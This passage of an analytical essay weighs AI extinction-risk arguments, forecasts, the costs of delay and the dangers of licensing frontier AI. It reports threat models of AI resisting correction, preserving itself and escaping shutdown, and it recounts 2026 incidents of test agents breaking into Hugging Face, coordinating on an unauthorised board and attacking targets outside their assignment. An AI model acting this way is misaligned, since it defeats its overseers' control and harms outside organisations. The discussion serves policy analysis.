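Such incentives don't make a claim false. Some of the paper's warning signs are also circular. One is a call for sweeping regulation, which someone with good grounds for expecting catastrophe would also make. Ignoring trade-offs is a better sign, because it concerns the quality of the argument. Yet the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the paper's first example of extreme rhetoric, didn't ignore them. He openly accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, a trade-off that people may find appalling.

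Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, recommended pausing new AI laws until the "hysteria" had passed. Lawmakers who followed that advice might still have been waiting three years later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026 that followed a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. Requiring lawmakers to wait for calm would stop them from acting whenever the public was worried, even if the worry was justified.

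Sceptics also point to earlier predictions of disaster. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine, and warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, though it now has about 8 billion. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) adds nuclear war, pollution and global warming to the list. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. It is weaker evidence that extinction is impossible, because if such a prediction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it. The list also mixes forecasts that failed with dangers that remain. The world has avoided nuclear war since 1945 partly because governments took the warnings seriously. Bengio, by contrast, cites cases in which companies put profit before safety, including the drug thalidomide and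 fossil fuels.

### "It could happen"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online, asked people who were worried about AI how it would cause extinction (Ng, 2023, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*). They mentioned a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, or an AI system inadvertently wiping people out, as people have wiped out other species. He found the answers vague and thought they amounted to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead hostile aliens here. He called the fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a US Senate forum.

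Ng is right that nobody should have to prove a negative. But the case for danger can be more specific than the answers he was given. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, separate misuse by malicious people from loss of control, and set out the argument for the second in roughly five steps:

1. People can't specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
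2. Whatever its goal, a system will tend to preserve itself and gather resources, because both help it to achieve that goal.
3. A system that can improve itself may quickly become far more capable than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it will resist.
5. If it is much more capable than they are, it will succeed.

A sceptic can dispute each step separately, which isn't true of Ng's aliens. Researchers can test existing models for signs of the first, second and fourth steps. The third and fifth concern systems that nobody has built, and Ng's complaint is strongest there. The chain also shows why reasonable people disagree so widely. If each step has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 3% chance of being true. At 80% per step, the chance is 33%.

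Bengio also responds to people who say that AI only predicts the next word or lacks true intelligence. He argues that danger depends on what a system can do, not on whether it thinks as humans do. He adds that AI could be dangerous without matching people at everything, because a model as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, which might then develop the missing abilities. He tells people who expect this to take decades that nobody knows when it will happen, and that laws and treaties can take many years to put in place. In testimony to Canadian legislators, recorded by openparliament.ca, he said that policy should help people see through the "fog" while making sure they avoid the catastrophic scenarios. These are good reasons to start work on laws early, but they don't establish how severe those laws should be.

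### Can anyone calculate the odds?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

A forecaster might estimate the risk by counting similar past events, as insurers do for car accidents. No past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution instead, but neither helps much in judging whether such a machine is possible or controllable. Alternatively, the forecaster might calculate the risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and politics, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings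 dressed up as numbers".

A good track record might make personal judgement credible, but some argue that it can't do so for very rare events. In their example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. One reports it honestly. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. Only about 1% of the events are that unlikely, and her error barely changes her score on each, so under a common scoring method their average scores differ by only about 0.01², or one in ten thousand. Random variation would hide a gap that small until each had made around 100 million forecasts. Under another common method, it would take about a trillion.

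Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters could greatly exaggerate the danger without anyone finding out. They suspect that many do, because people who believe in AI's power are more likely to study it, and because high estimates have become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They also note that a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. But few forecasters say zero, and track records are also poor at exposing estimates that are too low. Someone who says one in a million when the true probability is one in ten thousand would, on average, make 10,000 such forecasts before an event exposed the mistake.

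Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. If forecasts are this unreliable, he asked, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restrictions would increase the risk? They reply to such objections that people who want to limit freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but it isn't evidence that restrictions are dangerous. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting website Metaculus defends numbers for a different reason. She says probabilities let outsiders track who predicts AI progress well, which they can't do with words such as "serious" or "unlikely". This works for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support.

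The two sides also argue about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as an almost infinite loss, a negligible probability of it will outweigh everything else a government does. Bengio replies that the probability is not negligible, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put it at 5%, but this relies on the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor reject. His better answer is that many of the possible harms, such as severe damage to democracy, are finite, so lawmakers can weigh them in the ordinary way against the cost of preventing them.

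### What experts say when someone asks for a number

Bengio's 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an unusually large survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 15% of those contacted took part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another.

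| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 38% to 51% of respondents said at least 10%, depending on the wording |
| A separate group in the same survey | The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | As above |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half of answers from 0.25% to 12% |
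| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Middle half from almost zero to 1% |

The first two rows can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI might cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the median. The survey also combines extinction with disempowerment, which some people could survive, and researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Bates, gives another reason to be careful with a single figure. It estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. That average could come from everyone agreeing on 1.6%, or from a 10% chance that the danger is 15% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. In the second case,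 finding out which is true would be very valuable.

Months of argument in the tournament changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor would give the superforecasters more weight if they had to choose, because trained forecasters have often done better than specialists. But the superforecasters did worse than the specialists on AI progress. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Underestimating the speed of progress makes the lower estimates of danger less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that they are too low.

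Such numbers can still help with some decisions. A precaution is worth its cost if *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe, *r* the share of that chance the precaution removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A testing rule that costs $10 billion and removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile if *p* is above 1%. A long halt that costs $4 trillion and removes half the risk is worthwhile only if *p* is above 8%. The tournament's median estimates for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity were 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Both groups would therefore have reason to support the testing rule, but only the experts would have reason to support the halt.

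The disagreement among forecasters therefore matters most for the most expensive measures. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice for a different reason, recommending policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A ban on advanced AI would not help if the risk is negligible, and neither would doing nothing if it is high. Lawmakers can justify a policy that helps in both cases without agreeing on how likely the danger is.

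### Would there be time to step in?

Some sceptics accept that a dangerous AI is possible but think people would have many chances to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Others note that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips until machines ran the whole economy, that governments could refuse to connect it to weapons, and that somebody could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the argument that a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints and people could intervene at each, so they can prevent the disaster.

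One reply is that the checkpoints after the arrival of a superintelligence would probably not hold. By definition it would be better than people at planning and persuasion, so it might earn its own money, break into systems nobody had given it access to, and copy itself before anyone could switch it off. This reply is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes the machine has nearly every ability it would need to defeat the checkpoints. A sceptic can answer that real systems will have uneven abilities and that people will encounter the weaker systems first.

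Swoboda and colleagues' objection to the earlier checkpoint is more persuasive. People can decide not to build a dangerous system only if they recognise the danger in time and all agree to stop. Both are difficult because AI systems' abilities are unpredictable and developers are racing each other. Swoboda and colleagues add that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, where one of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, works. That evidence looks dated, since OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their own training. But both acted after something had gone wrong, and a checkpoint is most useful before that happens.

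A related argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so society should correct those faults and need not devote many resources to scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that one can trace almost any technological accident to some human failing by looking back far enough. They argue that the claim is therefore true but useless until someone specifies which failings matter, and that working this out may require studying the takeover scenarios. They also doubt that people can overcome their limitations well enough to manage a superintelligence.

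### How each side reads the incidents of 2026

An incident in July 2026 bears on both arguments. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached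 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Sceptics blame the attack on bad engineering. In an article on the conservative website Townhall, the software founder Akhil Verghese says that the agents "did exactly what they were told to do", which was to get the best result on a test. Abhi Kumar, who co-founded a voice AI company, says they were given an impossible task in an insecure test environment. The article also says that OpenAI had deliberately disabled key restrictions, and that its engineers saw what was happening and let the test continue. This last claim is hard to reconcile with Kumar's statement that nobody was watching the agents, or with OpenAI's account. OpenAI says it worked out on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after the attack ended and after Hugging Face had made it public.

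Several findings support the sceptics. The agents should not have been able to reach the internet, Anthropic's tests were badly configured, and both companies could have prevented what happened without a new scientific discovery. One can also accept METR's findings without believing that the agents were conscious or hated people. But the claim that the agents did "exactly what they were told" goes too far. OpenAI told its agents to do well in a test, not to break into another company or to organise through a hidden message board. Bengio had also warned about something close to Kumar's impossible task. He argued that when a system can't easily reach its goal within its safety rules, it will tend to look for loopholes, as a company's lawyers might. The sceptics and Bengio largely agree about what went wrong but disagree about whether better tests would be enough to fix it.

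In a later experiment, the UK government's AI Security Institute placed an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, where it could not reach real victims. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation was sealed, so a leaky test can't explain these results. They suggest that containment has to improve as models do, which supports the case for central control. However, the institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so the rates don't show how often the public version would do the same, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

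Neither reading settles whether AI could cause extinction. In July people found the agents and stopped them, as the checkpoint argument predicts, and the damage was small enough for the victims to recover. But people found the agents late, and a more capable system might do irreversible harm in the same number of days. The incidents also don't prove that a licensing agency would have prevented them. Townhall proposes relying on existing laws against negligence and unsafe products, which could work well for a break-in of this size, as long as the victim can discover who was responsible. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. A duty to monitor such tests and report accidents promptly would address that failure, whether the fault lay in the agents or in the people who built the test.

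## What does caution cost?

A duty to report accidents places little burden on developers, but holding back a capable model for a year could do the public a great deal of harm. Optimists about AI think advocates of central control fail to count this harm. It is easy to miss because when a patient dies before a new medicine arrives, people will tend to blame the disease rather than the delay.

### Andreessen's case for speed

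The best-known version of this argument is *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, published by his venture capital firm, a16z. Andreessen argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health and income to how well they settle conflicts, and that if AI adds to human intelligence, it should improve all of these further. He expects a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and doctor, faster growth, higher wages and cures for disease. He also expects fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer mistakes. He concludes that people have a moral obligation to develop AI and spread it.

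He thinks competition brings these benefits to ordinary people. A company earns most by selling to the whole world, so rivals keep cutting prices until nearly everyone can afford the technology. Regulation could replace that competition with a government-protected cartel. It could also let China overtake the United States, which he considers the greatest danger. He grants that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but thinks existing laws and AI-based defences are the right response.

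Three years later, some of these predictions have better evidence than others, and cures for all diseases and less deadly wars remain forecasts. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour. The evidence on tutoring is mixed. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey a chatbot for mathematics practice. The students did better while they had it, but scored 17% lower than their classmates once the researchers took it away. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. Nothing has yet disproved Andreessen's claim that technology never destroys jobs overall, though Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found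 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other occupations.

Most of this evidence concerns models that are already on sale. A licensing system for future frontier models would leave those in use, so during a delay people would go without only what the next model would add. That benefit is harder to estimate and could be much smaller or much larger.

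Andreessen is least convincing on the danger of AI. He says AI cannot want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, no more alive than a toaster. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay, points out that this is inconsistent with Andreessen's earlier promise of AI tutors with infinite compassion. Bengio's reply, that danger depends on what a system can do, applies here too. If there were no danger, any delay would be a waste, so only someone who thinks the danger is real needs to weigh the cost of caution.

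### The deaths that delay would allow

*AI's Future*, a Law & Liberty reply to Sam Altman's request that Congress create a licensing agency, argues that such an agency would make Americans less safe. Investors would hesitate to back a company that might fail to get a licence, so fewer companies would work on problems such as disease and climate change. Officials would also have more reason to block products than to approve them, because they would face public anger over a harmful product but few complaints about a useful one whose maker never got started. This could push the agency towards the strong form of the precautionary principle even if Congress had asked for a milder one.

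The essay's examples vary in strength. The Covid-19 vaccines depended mainly on decades of research into messenger RNA and viral proteins, though the essay credits AI with a crucial part in discovering them. Asteroids, another of its examples, threaten civilisation so rarely that delaying preparations for one by a few years adds very little risk. Disease is a much better example because it kills people every day.

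Bostrom, whose vulnerable world hypothesis is an argument for control, has since calculated the loss of life that delay might cause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that about 170,000 people die each day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%.

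This high figure depends almost entirely on the assumed 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would be 33%. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people alive now, so the calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations. And it compares launching immediately with never launching. When he allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer, a short pause is often best, typically months or a few years between having the system and fully releasing it. He favours building the system quickly and pausing then, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

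A one-year delay to a technology that ended nearly all deaths would lead to about 62 million more deaths. But Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and then time to spread. The number of deaths caused by pausing today therefore depends on whether the pause would delay the eventual cures by as long as the pause lasts, or whether trials and hospitals would hold them up anyway.

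In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom argues that older people have less time to wait, so the case ought to appeal to Haggstrom, who is 58. But Haggstrom fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### Nielsen's wary optimism

The scientist Michael Nielsen worked on AI until he began to doubt whether he should. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that the benefits and dangers of science and technology have the same source: as people understand nature better, small groups gain more power to do both good and harm. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks people will probably discover one if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence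 would lead them to discover it sooner. He presents this as his opinion and doesn't argue for it in detail.

Nielsen shares some of Andreessen's faith in defence, because whether a recipe causes ruin depends partly on what people have already invented. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to one with immunity. But he thinks there may be no defence against some recipes, and then people could protect themselves only by holding back the research that leads to them. The downside of caution therefore depends on what a rule delays. If it delays vaccines and software defences along with the dangerous research, people lose some safety as well as some prosperity.

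He also thinks people focus too much on whether AI will escape human control. A perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage on the orders of a despot or a doomsday cult. If he is right, a year spent only on making models obedient would provide less protection than it appears to.

### A break-even example

Suppose a year's delay costs society 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would cost 500. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, it saves 500 × *d* on average, so it is worth its cost when *d* is more than 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. Lowering the chance from 5% to 4.7% would be enough, and lowering it from 5% to 4.9% would not. The break-even point moves with the size of the catastrophe:

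| Cost of a catastrophe, if a year's delay costs 1 | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 20 | More than 5 percentage points |
| 100 | More than 1 point |
| 500 | More than 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | More than 0.01 points |

Nobody has measured how bad a catastrophe would be relative to a year's delay. The ratio is enormous for someone who counts every future generation, and far smaller for someone who counts only living people and expects AI to cure ageing soon.

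Nobody has measured *d* either. It depends on what people do with the year. If researchers learn nothing, *d* is zero, and if a careless rival takes the lead, *d* is negative and the delay is a mistake at any ratio. Two people who both put the risk at 5% can disagree about a pause because one expects a year of research to halve the risk and the other expects it to change nothing. Amodei is optimistic about what an extra year could achieve, but the economist Li Gan replies that optimism doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on, and adds in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much protection a month of such research provides.

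### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. In his model, society chooses how long to keep using it.

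To compare money with survival, he uses the value people place on their own lives. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average person consumes in a year. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life, in years of consumption.

At an annual risk of 1%, the right-hand side is currently 1% × 6, or 6%, so society should start. As people get richer, they value life more highly, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the annual risk is 2%, the right-hand side is already 12%, so society should never start.

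In Jones's model, how long society should use the AI depends on its risk aversion, γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the less extra consumption adds to the wellbeing of someone who is already well off. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and society should use the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit however rich people become, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk of extinction. At γ = 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years, with a gain of 27% and a risk of 2%.

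In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once. Jones calculates the highest chance of extinction society should accept, and considers what happens if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
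| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with a γ of 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, while longer lives justify a great deal. Andreessen's promise of prosperity is therefore a much weaker reason to accept the risk than the hope of curing disease. The median AI researcher estimates a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment. For γ = 2, that is almost exactly the highest acceptable risk if AI brings only growth, and far below the highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate. Poorer people should accept larger risks than richer ones, because they have more to gain from higher consumption. Regulators in rich countries may therefore be more cautious than much of the world would want.

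Jones says his annual risks are "completely made up", and he aims to show which assumptions matter. He treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would disagree, and they should accept less risk than the table allows. He also leaves out the choice to wait until AI is safer. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds that choice and, after a 2025 correction to its code, finds that pausing is best in some cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion than Jones: with realistic risk aversion, a planner acting for everyone would probably avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe.

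### Nuclear power and drug approval

Optimists often cite nuclear power as an industry in which they think caution led to deaths. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. Germany closed many of its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan and burned more coal. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by dirtier air.

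These studies measure the cost of doing without reactors, not the cost of regulating them. Nuclear power's good safety record may be partly due to strict rules, and nobody can count the accidents those rules prevented.

Research on drugs comes closer to measuring the cost of regulation itself. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the law more than halved the flow of new drugs and cost patients more than it saved them. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues studied a 1990s reform that sped up reviews at the Food and Drug Administration. They estimated that it saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. But the reform paid for more reviewers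 by charging companies fees, and it kept the requirement for proof, so it is better evidence for a well-staffed regulator than for having none. Caution also saved people from thalidomide. The agency declined to approve the drug, which harmed more than 10,000 babies, mostly in other countries.

The comparison with AI fails in two important ways. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug or close a faulty reactor, and although either may do terrible harm, neither threatens everyone. AI could do irreversible harm, which makes caution more valuable for AI than for drugs. Drug regulators also have a trusted test, the clinical trial, while AI regulators have nothing comparable. Without a good test, officials are more likely to block safe models and approve dangerous ones, so caution has greater downsides.

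### What would slowing alone lose to China?

Andreessen takes his policy on China from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union: "We win, they lose." He argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad. If the United States slowed down alone, it would suffer the ordinary losses from delay and might also give up military and political advantages. The world might still get the dangerous model from another country. In the break-even example, the loss from delay would then be more than 1 unit, and the delay might not reduce the risk at all.

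The loss from caution depends on how far ahead the United States is. Gan uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's model tests whether a year's delay would be enough.

In Gan's scenario, the most advanced stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed, so a year's delay gives a company 30 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the regulator allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months if the company devoted all its computing power to safety. It could therefore meet the deadline, but only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and in practice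 somewhat more than that, because the company also has to build the model.

A company that waits a year can also catch up using a smaller share of its computers. Its computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so it could do its planned research with an eighth of its computers instead of half. The rest could continue working on safety or serve customers. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8% even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

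These numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the model leaves out how a rival would respond. In the model, a country could use its lead for safety research if that research is productive enough, but nobody has measured how productive it is. A government would also have to be sure that its companies used the time for safety rather than quietly continuing to race.

The United States and China could avoid much of the cost by slowing down together, but their agreements in late 2026 covered communication and did not address the pace of development. At their September summit, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that future talks could cover AI agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state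 groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In November, before another Trump–Xi meeting planned for Shenzhen, Bessent said both sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, as Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports.

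The White House announcement of a US-China warning channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and didn't define which incidents would call for its use or what each side would disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be near the limit of what the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The channel was probably easier to agree on because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

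### Could an accident cost more than regulation?

Supporters of caution can reply that haste is the greater threat to progress, because a bad accident could set AI back further than regulation would. The history of nuclear power partly supports this. Germany closed reactors because of the Fukushima accident in Japan. But American utilities had largely stopped ordering new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, because costs had risen and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected. Accidents therefore explain only part of the industry's decline.

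The AI incidents of July 2026 had a milder effect. OpenAI paused some of its training and politicians proposed new laws, but no government halted the industry. A deadly accident might provoke a much stronger reaction. Suppose it led to a ten-year halt, a loss of 10 units in the break-even example. If avoiding that halt were the only benefit, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it made the accident less likely by more than 10 percentage points. An extra month of testing would lose a twelfth as much as a year's delay, so it would need to lower the chance by only about 0.8 points. Fear of a backlash is therefore a much better reason for a month of testing than for a year's pause.

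## Could central control be more dangerous than the AI it restrains?

Even a month of extra testing requires somebody with the power to insist on it. Howard's main objection to licensing is that this power could put an extremely powerful technology into very few hands, so a system designed to prevent a disaster could cause one.

He and two colleagues had made a shorter version of the case six weeks earlier, in reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the greatest dangers of past technologies came from the people who controlled them and used them to gather wealth and power. They added that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also questioned the signatories' sincerity, arguing that company leaders who believed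 that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. Taken literally, that advice would concentrate power even more than licensing would.

### Howard's argument, step by step

1. A regulator insists on a guarantee of safety that no general-purpose model can meet.
2. The public therefore gets a restricted service, while a few companies keep the full model.
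3. People with the full model can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build a better one, so their advantage grows.
4. Anyone who wants money or power now needs full access. Some will train their own models, some will seek jobs in the companies or in the agency that grants licences, and others will steal the weights, which are easy to copy.
5. A few groups, chosen largely for wealth or ruthlessness, may become more powerful than any state. Societies have historically undone such differences in power only through violence.

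Howard's warning applies only if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. If AI stops improving before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, he expects licensing to do little harm beyond protecting some established companies, and writes that "we can live with it". People who fear extinction also assume AI will become that powerful, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should control it. Howard's essay also cites forecasters who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at less than 1%. If they are right, neither the models nor a monopoly over them is an urgent danger.

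### Where the argument holds and where it weakens

A regulator could avoid the first step by asking for reasonable precautions. But officials may demand more, as an American dispute in June 2026 suggests. The government objected to a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. The government thought the flaw was much more serious than Anthropic suggested. If Anthropic's account is right, though, officials came close to demanding the guarantee that Howard predicted.

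The second step doesn't need a regulator. Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model only to selected companies and agencies, so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Most other frontier companies also keep their weights private by choice. Licensing would add a legal barrier to publishing a frontier model's weights, and how much that matters depends on whether anyone would otherwise have published them.

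Amodei's observation that AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors supports the third step. The fourth step is in tension with the third, because a few companies won't keep their advantage for long if thieves can easily copy the weights. Howard's answer is that criminals, governments and well-connected people would all obtain copies, while law-abiding people would not. This answer is coherent and describes a bad outcome, but it also supports guarding the weights better, which an agency could make a condition of every licence.

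The conclusion also assumes that licences would be scarce, but an agency could approve every developer that met its standard, just as governments license millions of drivers without capping their number. An agency with no formal limit might still exclude newcomers. In one of the fictional sketches in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a small group asks for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work. The regulator refuses, while approving huge requests from military contractors, because it wrote its forms with established applicants in mind. The sketch proves nothing, and its author offers it only to illustrate a pattern, but the pattern is familiar from other permit systems.

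The cost of training is a larger problem for Howard's argument. He acknowledges that Google already has more data than anyone else, gets more from the users of its products, makes its own chips and runs its own data centres. If training costs alone would limit the field to five frontier developers, and licensing would reduce it to four, then licensing is a minor cause of the concentration and abolishing it would do little for the public.

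### Is a powerful model safer in many hands?

Suppose, with invented figures, that five companies hold the full model and each has a 2% chance of using it to seize power. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%. Now suppose that a million people hold it and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to attempt mass murder. The chance of at least one attempt is 63%. What happens next depends on the defenders:

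| Share of attempts that defenders stop | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1% |

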